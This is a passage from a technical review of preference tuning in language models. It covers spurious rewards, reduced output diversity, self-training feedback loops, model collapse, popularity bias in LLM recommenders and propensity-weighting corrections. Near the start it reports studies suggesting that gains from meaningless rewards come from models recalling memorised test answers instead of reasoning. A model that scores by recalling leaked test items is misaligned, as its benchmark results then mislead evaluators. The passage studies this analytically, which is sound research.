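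Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even with meaningless rewards. But if both kinds of answer had kept their original accuracy, switching entirely to code would have raised overall accuracy by only 11.5 points, so something else must have improved too.

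Researchers have offered three main explanations, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, calls the question open.

In a later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change the model's probabilities. Random rewards favour no response on average, but clipping can tilt the updates towards behaviour that was already likely. If they are right, this preference for frequent behaviour comes from the algorithm alone. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that the tilt is too small to explain the effect and that stronger models do better because random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers.

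*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test questions in the training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated calculations, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

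Memorised questions can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, since Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also saw gains on synthetic arithmetic in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from soon after its developers had switched to more selective, task-focused text. After training on the same responses from the later checkpoint, with the same random rewards, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. The quality of the sampled responses therefore can't fully explain the difference either.

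In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Choosing the best run requires knowing the right answers, so these results show what a model can reach rather than what random rewards usually achieve.

Under all these explanations, most of the improvement could come from the base model. A rise in accuracy is good evidence that a reward carries information about quality only if the rise is clearly larger than the one a random reward produces, preferably in more than one model family.

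### Did preference tuning reduce variety?

If preference tuning selects from responses the base model already gives, it should also make the tuned model's responses more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, 2024) found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the same study found no meaningful difference in variety on instruction-following tasks.

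*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tests models on tasks where predictability is a fault, because on other tasks less variety can mean fewer mistakes. Base models were better at picking random numbers and at games that reward unpredictable play. Their poems were also more original, but less pleasant, than those of the tuned models.

A model can also keep giving an answer that isn't especially common. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city, though people surely write about London more often.

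Changing the sampling method doesn't fix the problem either. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that in 14 models, many acceptable next tokens ranked low, among unacceptable ones. Raising the temperature therefore lets in nonsense along with the missing variety.

Users had earlier noticed that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, heavily favoured 97 when asked for a random number up to 100, and many blamed RLHF. It later emerged that OpenAI had made the model by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated responses. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a blog post, tested the next model, which was trained with RLHF, and found no such bias towards 97. Across several prompts, the base model's answers weren't consistently more varied than those of the tuned models.

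Commenters objected that the post measured variety one token at a time. One example was a model that OpenAI had trained to write positive text. Its stories all ended up at wedding parties, even though their wording could vary a lot. The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of preferences, because selecting highly rated responses for supervised fine-tuning uses people's preferences too.

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much the meaning of Olmo 3's responses varied after each training stage, which settled much of this for one model family. The figures give that variation as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks.

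| Version | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Direct answers | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93 |

Fine-tuning and DPO can each reduce variety, and the training data affect the stage at which this happens. The reasoning version was fine-tuned on solutions from just two other models and lost 62% of the base model's variety at that stage, which left less for DPO to remove. Developers then trained the fine-tuned reasoning version on text from more sources to make the direct-answer version, which regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed much of what it had regained.

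Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct responses only, to see how much of the drop came from removing errors. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop remained. On maths, 57% to 64% remained, and on one of the two programming tests, less than 10%. Tuning therefore narrows the range of correct answers, by an amount that depends heavily on the task. The method can't show whether the surviving correct answers were the clearest or merely the most likely.

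Stories have no correct subset to examine. The judge nearly always preferred the tuned models' stories, but it compared them one pair at a time, so it could not detect that their variety had fallen by 63%. Each story could be better than the base model's even as the collection became less varied.

Some tuned models give answers at least as varied as people's. Skobelev and colleagues asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer social surveys, then compared how often two of a model's answers matched with how often two people's did. For example, if people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, two people's answers match half the time. If a model says yes 90% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time, a ratio of 1.64. Three of the models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, but the fourth's was close to 1. On programming problems, two models wrote more varied solutions than people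 did.

Fine-tuning on real people's answers largely corrected the imbalance. After about 3,000 examples, all four models' typical ratios were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level, and the model that started closest became much too uniform before it recovered. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee the right answers, since a model that says no 90% of the time would have a ratio of 1 when compared with a population that says yes 90% of the time. The correction also required human answers, which a preference dataset doesn't supply when it records only which of two responses was preferred.

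## What happens when a model's outputs become training data

Tuned models tend to give less varied responses than their base models, and some of those responses later become training data. If each round of training slightly favours common responses, the effect could build up, as it did in the simulated recommenders that retrained on clicks they had helped produce. How far it builds up depends on what new information enters each round.

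### Three loops in practice

Developers often repeat preference tuning in rounds, with annotators labelling new responses from the current model each time. *PILAF* (2025) tests one such method, iterative DPO. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) removes the outside annotators, so each version of the model trains on pairs that the previous version wrote and judged.

A judge can also come from the same family as the model whose outputs it labels. Chatbot text that people publish can also end up in the pretraining data of later models.

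| Loop | What feeds back | What can be new each round |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated preference tuning | The model's own responses | Human labels, or the results of a correctness check |
| Labels from a related AI judge | Responses and judgements from similar models | New prompts, and anything the judge knows that the model doesn't |
| Pretraining on published text | Model text that people posted | New human writing, and people's choices about what to post |

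### How a small preference compounds

Take two equally good responses, and suppose the model writes the common one 60% of the time and the rare one 40%. The odds are 1.5 to 1. If each round multiplies them by a constant k, the odds after n rounds are

1.5 × k^n.

The common response's share then grows as follows:

| k | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.1 | 71% | 80% | 91% |
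| 1.2 | 79% | 90% | 98% |

Under the KL-penalised objective, k is e^(d/β), where d is the difference between the two rewards. With β at 0.1, a difference of only 0.018 gives a k of 1.2. Labellers who pick the common response 50.5% of the time would produce that difference.

This calculation assumes that each round penalizes departures from the previous round's model. Under that assumption, ten rounds at a β of 0.1 allow as much change as one round at 0.01. If developers keep the original reference model, the ideal odds stay at 1.5 × k, which is a probability of 64% for a k of 1.2, no matter how many rounds they run.

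New labels from people who judge the two responses fairly would bring k down to 1. The common response's share would stop growing, but a response that has already fallen to 2% would stay there. A correctness check pushes k below 1 when the common response is wrong, but when both responses are right, the check doesn't favour the rare one.

Mixing in human text pulls the shares back. Suppose each round starts with a k of 1.2, and developers then train the next model on a blend of the current model's output and human text with the original 60:40 split. The common response settles at 64% if half the blend is human text, and at 82% if a tenth is.

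The odds grow faster if the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model, as in the training loop that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses. The preference then strengthens as the response becomes more common. With β at 1, an ideal round squares the odds, so the common response rises from 60% to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds.

People's tastes may change too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which users pick their favourite from several outputs and their preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. When the model trains only on the users' picks, any output with a large enough early lead eventually takes over. With a large enough share of fixed reference data, the system instead settles into the same state wherever it starts. These are theorems about a simplified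 model, and they assume the drift in taste that makes an early lead so valuable.

### Tests of repeated training

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave open models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then trained each new model on text from the one before. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

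Supervised fine-tuning rarely amplified a trait. When models wrote free-form documents for their successors, only 12 of 270 runs met the threshold for amplification. With chat responses, one set-up amplified superstitious optimism when it started from 24 examples, but when it started from 26, the trait nearly disappeared by the sixth cycle. Each of these cycles restarted from the original model, so the trait could pass from one cycle to the next only through the text.

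DPO reliably amplified traits when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights. Restarting from the original weights mostly prevented this, as we would expect if the compounding depends on the reference model changing each cycle. The exception was training with a constant learning rate on a large dataset, where the trait grew but stopped growing after the second cycle.

In the DPO experiment, Roe and colleagues always marked the newer model's response as chosen and the original model's as rejected, to imitate users who keep preferring recent outputs. The experiment shows what happens when labels are this consistent, but it doesn't show that real labels are. A model can also amplify a trait without losing variety. As the superstitious optimism grew, the models at first spread their probability over more possible next tokens, and the spread shrank only in runs where the writing badly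 deteriorated.

Repeated tuning can also keep improving a model. *SelfCite* (2025), which tunes models to identify the passages that support their statements, ran three rounds of SimPO with 2,000 new examples in each. The first round helped most, but the later ones helped too. *DIVE* (2025) warns that responses lose more variety with each round of such tuning. It proposes sampling more responses to each question and choosing training pairs from every earlier round, which keeps older and possibly rarer responses in the data.

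### Recommenders built from language models

Some developers now use language models as recommenders, so researchers can directly test whether preference tuning creates popularity bias. In *SPRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to name an item a user would want next. Developers usually apply DPO to this task by treating an item the user picked as the chosen response and a random other item as the rejected one.

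The user may never have seen the rejected item. A popular item therefore often appears as chosen but is rejected no more often than any other. Gao and colleagues show that the ideal result is

π*(item) ∝ π_ref(item) × (p / q)^(1/β),

where p is how often the item appears as chosen and q how often it appears as rejected. If every item has the same q and β is 0.1, an item that users pick twice as often as another gains a further factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Ordinary preference data for chatbots don't have this particular flaw, because the labeller reads both responses.

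In one test, the model had to recommend films or books without any information about the user. Fine-tuning made it slightly favour the most popular fifth of the items, and after DPO almost all its recommendations came from that fifth. But with no information about a user, the most popular item is also the best single guess.

The remedy, SPRec, uses the model's own recommendations as the rejected items, so an item that the model recommends too often is also rejected more often. In each of five rounds, the model first trains on users' real choices and is then trained to favor those choices over its own latest output. In the formula, q becomes the model's current probability for the item, so this correction stops when the model recommends each item as often as users choose it. SPRec therefore corrects over-recommendation but would preserve any popularity bias already in users' choices.

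Gao and colleagues also ran a fuller test that gave the model each user's history. The table shows the share of recommendations that went to the three most recommended items, in about 1,000 test cases per dataset. The DPO column is for a version of DPO that uses several random rejected items.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning only | DPO | SPRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 25.6% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
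| Goodreads (books) | 31.7% | 32.7% | 21.7% |
| Amazon CDs and vinyl | 26.0% | 21.2% | 16.7% |
| Steam (games) | 39.1% | 35.1% | 25.6% |

SPRec spread its recommendations more widely on all four datasets. But Goodreads was the only dataset where DPO concentrated recommendations more than fine-tuning alone, and the difference was slight. The large effect in the test without user histories mostly disappeared when the model had some information about the user.

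The self-play examples seem to matter. Replacing them with random items raised the top three's share to 22.2% on MovieLens and 33.8% on Goodreads, though it made almost no difference on Steam. More varied recommendations can be less accurate. On Goodreads, the user's actual next choice was among SPRec's top five suggestions 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.2% for DPO. Dropping the fine-tuning step on MovieLens reduced the top three's share to 8.4%, but it also reduced the hit rate from 3.9% to 1.8%.

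In the Amazon study *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024) found less popularity bias in language models than in standard recommenders. Using MovieLens data, they asked general-purpose models for ten films based on a user's viewing history. They measured bias as the average log of the number of ratings for the recommended films, minus the same average for films the user had watched. GPT-4 scored 0.39, so its typical suggestion had about 1.5 times as many ratings as the user's typical film. Two standard methods, which rely on similar users and similar films, scored 0.63 and 0.96, or about 1.9 and 2.6 times as many.

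These language models weren't trained on the service's clicks, so they hadn't been through the loop Gao and colleagues worry about. They were also much less accurate. In 8% of cases, GPT-4's ten suggestions included a film the user went on to choose, compared with 41% for the method based on similar users. Asking GPT-4 to avoid mainstream films made its suggestions less popular than the user's own films, but the hit rate fell to 0.5%. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which counted good niche suggestions as misses if they weren't in the catalogue.

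Later results are mixed. *EchoTrace* (2026) found that two systems that use language models to generate extra data for a recommender increased popularity bias on all three datasets tested. A third system, in which the language model makes the recommendations, kept the bias about the same or slightly reduced it. That may be partly because it recommended items that don't exist, which look like variety. *SPLiT* finds the bias at an earlier step, when a language model summarises a user's tastes and gives too much weight to popular genres. Choosing less biased summaries improved ranking accuracy by 13.8% over the best alternative. The strength of the bias therefore depends partly on what the language model does in the system and whether it trains on the system's clicks.

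### Do different models give the same answers?

If models learn from one another's text, their answers should become more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues compared responses from 25 models to 100 open-ended requests, using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a phone case.

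Answers to the same request are bound to be somewhat similar, though. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of responses expressing different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded the 0.8 threshold used to show convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison.

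Neither study shows that a loop caused the similarity. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources or contamination with synthetic text as possible explanations. Models could also give similar answers because people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of what the crowdworkers submitted. The same problem could affect preference data, where supposedly new human input might come from a model.

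### Model text in pretraining

Rare text can disappear even if nobody prefers the common text. Suppose a model uses an unusual phrase in one of every 1,000 responses on average, and the next model learns only from 1,000 of those responses. The phrase has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them, in which case a model that only copies the frequencies it observes will never use it. Researchers call this loss of rare text over several generations model collapse, though they also use the term for other kinds of deterioration.

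Keeping the original data makes a large difference. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it. The table shows the loss on held-out original stories, where lower is better.

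| Model | First model | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| The same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

The models that kept earlier data also had more data to train on. But when the researchers gave the smallest model equally large datasets made entirely of synthetic text, its loss still rose to 2.18. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so these experiments test the effect of keeping the first dataset and not of keeping human writing.)

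Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression. If new data replace old data, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the error after ten generations is ten times the error after one. If the data accumulate, generation i adds 1/i² as much error as the first, because its data are a shrinking share of the total. The error after ten generations is 1.55 times the error after one, and it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times that error.

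Other work sounds more pessimistic. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) cites research on "strong model collapse", in which even a small proportion of synthetic data eventually stops a model from improving as its dataset grows. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that accumulating data can't make models better from one generation to the next. Both findings are compatible with a limit on the error, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

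In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and they trace much of the disagreement to such differences. They expect models to lose some rare material, but not to decline catastrophically as long as real data stay in the mix. Gerstgrasser and colleagues may have seen this loss in an image experiment. When they kept the old data, generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

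The low-temperature row in the table is the closest to what preference tuning might do, since a low temperature also favours responses that were already likely. Training on this text raised the loss greatly when it replaced the original stories, but barely when it was added to them. However, the loss is an average over all the held-out text, so it could stay low even if the model had become much worse at predicting many of the rarest phrases.

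## Which propensity corrections carry over

Inverse propensity weighting lets a recommender give more weight to likes for rarely shown films, for example by counting one like as twenty. Several teams have adapted this method to preference tuning, where rare responses seem to need the same correction. But the weights are much harder to use on text, and most of the adaptations correct something other than a preference for what was already frequent.

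### What the correction needs

The correction needs accurate propensities. Developers of most recommenders have to estimate them, but in alignment, a developer who kept the language model and its sampling settings can calculate the exact probability of each response.

Many preference datasets lack this advantage because their responses came from several models, some of them closed. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) suggest fine-tuning a model on the responses and using its probabilities as estimates when the original ones are unknown.

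Every propensity must also be above zero. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that language models satisfy this condition automatically, because they give every possible token some probability. But common sampling settings can break it. For example, top-p sampling with p at 0.95 draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, so a response that needs any other token cannot appear.

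Even with plain sampling, a good response with a tiny probability will almost certainly be missing from the data, which leaves nothing to weight.

Correct weights may also make no difference. The theorem by Dumoulin and colleagues implies that such weights can change the fitted rewards only if data are limited, labellers disagree or the reward model is too simple. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* examines the causal assumptions behind reward models and argues for targeted interventions to overcome the limits of observational data.

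### Two responses of 200 tokens

Suppose responses A and B each have 200 tokens, with average log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.5 per token under the model that wrote them. Their total probabilities are about 10⁻⁸⁷ and 10⁻¹³⁰. If we divide each response's weight by its probability, B counts as much as 3 × 10⁴³ copies of A.

Most alignment methods use a milder version called importance weighting. They weight each response by its probability under the target model, usually the one in training, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. A response that the target model is twice as likely to write gets twice the weight.

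These ratios can still explode. If tuning raises A's average log-probability by 0.1 per token and lowers B's by 0.1, A's ratio is e²⁰ and B's is e⁻²⁰. Here are the usual ways of taming them:

| Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | 490 million | 0.000000002 |
| Clipped to between 0.1 and 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Normalised to average 1 | 2 | almost 0 |
| Per-token average | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| Raised to the power 0.001 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

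Clipping gives a ratio of 11 the same weight as one of 490 million. With long responses, most ratios may lie outside the limits, so the weight shows little more than whether tuning made a response more or less likely.

Normalising fixes the scale but not the imbalance. If the logarithms of the ratios follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then n weighted responses carry about as much information as

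n × e^(−s²)

unweighted ones. With s at 1, that is 37% of the data. With s at 5, it takes about 72 billion responses to match a single unweighted one. For 200-token responses, an s of 5 is a spread of only 0.025 per token.

For a 200-token response, the per-token version takes the 200th root of the ratio. This keeps the weights close together, but the weighted data no longer represent what the new model would write, so the proof that the estimate is unbiased no longer applies. Flattening, which raises the ratio to a small power, has the same drawback. The per-token version is a form of flattening in which the power is one divided by the response's length.

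### Keeping the reward model up to date

Ackermann and colleagues use importance weights on the reward model, which can become inaccurate as reinforcement learning moves the tuned model away from the reward model's training data. The remedy is to pause, retrain the reward model on the same labelled pairs, and multiply each pair's loss by

w = [π_θ(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] × [π_θ(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)].

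This needs no new labels or responses. A reward model that can't fit all text equally well will then concentrate on the kind the tuned model now writes.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the weighted reward model approaches the best one available for the current model's text. Their proof uses an error bound proportional to the largest possible weight. A pair of responses that both resemble A already has a weight of about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the bound guarantees very little for long text.

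The raw weights did work in a toy problem where each response was a point on a plane and the reward model had only four hidden units. Training with them came close to the best solution in three rounds, while standard training stalled.

For language models, the team flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A larger reward model, used in place of human judges, compared the tuned model's summaries with reference summaries. For a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the share of comparisons the tuned model won rose from 62.9% with standard reinforcement learning to 73.6% with the full method, averaged over three runs. A Qwen model's win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%.

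The full method also changes the KL penalty. Each time it retrains the reward model, it replaces the reference model in the penalty with the latest tuned model. Another test on Pythia separated these changes, with one run of each version:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| New KL reference, no reweighting | 67.5% |
| Full method, one reweighting | 68.6% |
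| Full method, two reweightings | 71.7% |

Most of the first gain came from the new reference. The further 1.1 points from one reweighting could easily be chance, since results in the main experiment varied by two or three points between runs. Raising the weights to the power of 0.001 also turns a weight of 10²⁰ into 1.05, so the pairs are weighted almost equally. Powers of up to 0.03 allow larger differences in weight but did not steadily improve the results.

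These results therefore support updating the reference model more than they support propensity weighting. But when labels are biased, updating it can make a small preference for common responses compound from round to round.

### Giving likely pairs more weight

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, start from a related problem. DPO often trains on responses written by other models, some of which the model in training would hardly ever produce. Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) multiplies each pair's DPO loss by w(chosen) × w(rejected), where

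w(response) = exp(average log-probability per token under the current model).

Response A above would get a weight of 0.37 and B 0.22. This is the reverse of inverse propensity weighting, since rare responses count for less. The aim is to imitate training on the model's own samples, where likely responses appear more often.

But the formula leaves out the probability under the model that generated the data. Ackermann and colleagues show that the whole-response version is a correct importance weight only if that model gave every response the same probability. They still consider it a reasonable heuristic when the original probabilities are unknown.

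Zhou and colleagues noticed that even the model's own responses could get low weights if a prompt allowed many continuations. They therefore divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that point. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this average is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46, and the adjusted values are 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22. The adjustment reduces the penalty on responses to uncertain prompts, but at any point the common token still adds more to the weight than the rare one.

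Zhou and colleagues trained on 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with five runs per method. On AlpacaEval 2, WPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from DPO's 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B. Average scores on another benchmark, MT-bench, barely changed, although a GPT-4 judge preferred WPO's answers in about 60% of direct comparisons.

Weighting pairs only by the probability of the rejected response worked about as well as the full method, while weighting them only by the probability of the chosen response usually did worse than ordinary DPO. The gain seems to come mostly from discouraging bad responses that the model might actually write, much as SPRec does for recommendations.

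WPO's advantage isn't consistent across studies. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, it beat DPO in only three of six comparisons. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) also notes that WPO keeps DPO's relative objective, so likelihood displacement can still occur.

### Doubly robust alignment

Xu and colleagues estimate the chance that people will prefer a response from the tuned model to one from the reference model. They start with the predictions of a preference model, then correct them using real labels. For each labelled pair, the estimate is

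predicted win rate + ½ × (w₁ − w₂) × (Z − g).

Here w₁ and w₂ are the importance weights of the two responses, Z is 1 if the labeller preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, and g is the preference model's predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first. If w₁ is 3, w₂ is 0.5, g is 0.6 and the labeller prefers the first response, the correction adds 0.5.

As in the recommender version, either the preference model or the sampling probabilities can be wrong, provided the other is right. Xu and colleagues tested this by estimating how often a tuned model's film reviews would beat those of its reference model. The true figure was 68.1%. To introduce errors, they replaced the preference model's predictions with random numbers and took the sampling probabilities from the wrong model. The error in the estimate became small as the data grew if either component was correct, but with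 both wrong it was much larger and hardly improved after 800 examples.

The theory requires a limit on the weights. With the raw weights of A and B from the table, the same correction would add about 97 million to an estimate that should lie between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues clip the weights during training, which makes the correction usable but weakens its protection against a faulty preference model.

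In tests on summaries judged by GPT-4o, the method beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5%. In dialogue, the version that used a Bradley–Terry preference model beat standard reinforcement learning 57% of the time and did about as well as DPO. A version with a more flexible preference model did best. The method doesn't assume that a single reward explains everyone's choices, so some of the gain may come from dropping that assumption rather than from the weights.

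### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use a small set of human labels to measure an AI judge's bias and subtract it. Their debiased version of DPO minimises

average loss on AI-labelled pairs − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label),

where the second average covers pairs that have both kinds of label. The weight w is a density ratio. It divides the pair's probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled data by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled data. If one model wrote both sets, w is 1.

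Suppose an AI judge picks the more likely of two equally good responses 60% of the time, and people do so 55% of the time. The human-labelled pairs show this five-point gap, and subtracting it corrects the judge's rate on average. The less the judge and the humans disagree, the fewer human labels this takes.

To imitate a poor judge, Xia and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random, then restored the true labels for a random 20% of the pairs. In a more realistic test, a small Qwen model labeled the pairs and a larger one replaced the human. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table shows win rates, which aren't comparable between rows because the opponents and judges differ.

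| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small Qwen judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovers much of what was lost to the bad labels. But in all four tests the same source supplied both sets of pairs, so the correct density ratio was always 1. The results therefore support the subtraction but provide little evidence about the weighting. Random reversals also don't depend on how likely the text is. The small Qwen judge might be biased toward likely text, but the larger Qwen model could share that bias.

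A companion method, DIPO, trains on new responses, so its weights change as the model changes. It needs clipping to keep training stable. On summaries, DIPO had a win rate of 71.7%, compared with 66.2% for its uncorrected counterpart, but an uncorrected method that trained on a fixed dataset reached 73.1%. The evidence for correction is therefore weaker when training on new responses, where the weights play a larger role, although the methods also differ in other ways.

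### Learning from copies and clicks

The closest counterpart to the recommender problem is feedback from ordinary use. A chatbot's users may copy a good answer into a document, but they may also read it, like it and move on. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for such data. They model a copy as

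feedback = preference × action.

Preference is 1 if the user likes the response, and action is 1 if the user is inclined to give feedback on it. A copy appears only when both are 1, so every response belongs to one of four groups, three of which look identical in the data:

- Positive and active: the user likes the response and copies it.
- Negative and active: the user would have copied a good response but dislikes this one.
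- Positive and passive: the user likes the response but doesn't copy it.
- Negative and passive: the user dislikes the response and wouldn't have copied it anyway.

One small network estimates the chance p that the user likes a response, and another estimates the chance t that the user is inclined to act. If there was no copy, the chance that the user liked the response anyway is

p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t).

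Suppose two uncopied responses both have a p of 0.7. One answers a factual question, where t is 0.8, and the other is part of a casual chat, where t is 0.1.

| Group | Factual answer | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|
| Negative and active | 55% | 3% |
| Positive and passive | 32% | 68% |
| Negative and passive | 14% | 29% |

The missing copy is strong evidence against the factual answer but almost no evidence against the chat. ImplicitRM trains the reward model as if the factual answer had a 32% chance of being liked and the chat had a 68% chance, then updates both estimates and repeats the process.

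Wang and colleagues compared reward models by R², the share of the variation in true preferences that a model's predictions explain. A model that scores 0 predicts no better than always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every uncopied response as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
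| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Stabilised doubly robust | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Best of the other baselines | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The basic propensity-weighted and doubly robust methods sometimes did worse than no correction. Wang and colleagues had adapted them to this task by counting every uncopied response as disliked, which mislabels the ones users liked but didn't copy. The strongest baselines allow for such responses, but most assume that all uncopied responses are equally likely to have been liked.

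The better reward model also helped in later training. After a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with it using reinforcement learning, an AI judge rated 92.6% of the Qwen model's responses safe on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests. The figure was 83.8% when the reward model had counted every uncopied response as disliked.

Wang and colleagues simulated users' copying in these experiments, after converting ratings from existing datasets into likes and dislikes. They set the chance of copying at 1 for liked responses and one half for disliked ones, then randomly hid or restored copies to control how many liked responses had one. The simulated copying therefore didn't depend on whether a prompt was a factual question or a casual chat, the difference that motivated the method. The proof also assumes that liking and copying are independent given the prompt and response, whereas the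 simulation made copying depend directly on liking.

Real copies are harder to interpret. If 8% of users copy a response, it could be that 80% like it and 10% of those copy it, or that 10% like it and 80% of those copy it. ImplicitRM's training formulas treat preference and action symmetrically, so copies alone can't show which estimate is for preference and which is for action. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but those are hard to get right. Asking some users whether they liked a response would help to separate preference from action.

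### A taste for likely text

These weights don't change which response a labeller chose. Weighting a pair multiplies both responses' wins by the same factor, just as showing the pair more often does. If labellers pick the more likely of two equally good responses 60% of the time, the weighted labels still favour it 60 to 40.

More data doesn't remove the bias either. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI judge that prefers long answers. Without unbiased human labels, more judgements from that judge only make the biased estimate more precise. The same applies to a judge that prefers likely answers.

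The corrections therefore remove different biases, and most leave this one alone:

| Correction | What it aims to remove | If labellers favour likely text |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted reward model | Errors on text that the tuned model now writes | The reward model still learns the preference |
| WPO | The mismatch between training pairs and the model's own responses | The labels keep the preference |
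| Doubly robust alignment | Errors in the preference model or the sampling probabilities | The preference is part of what it estimates |
| Debiased DPO | Differences between AI and human labels | Only the AI judge's extra preference goes |
| ImplicitRM | False dislikes from missing copies | The preference stays if users really like such text |

ImplicitRM could in principle remove a related bias. If people copied stock phrases more often only because they were easy to reuse, the difference would reflect their propensity to copy rather than a preference for those phrases. Debiased DPO can reduce an AI judge's preference for likely text to the human level, but it treats the human labels as the truth, so any such preference that people and the judge share remains in the reward.

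## Removing likelihood from the reward, and what is lost

Propensity weights do not remove a preference for likely text, so a more direct approach is to take likelihood out of the reward, much as MACR and PDA take popularity out of a recommender's scores.

### Subtracting likelihood

If the reward is r_true + α × log π_ref(response) and developers know α, they can subtract the second term:

corrected reward = r − α × log π_ref(response).

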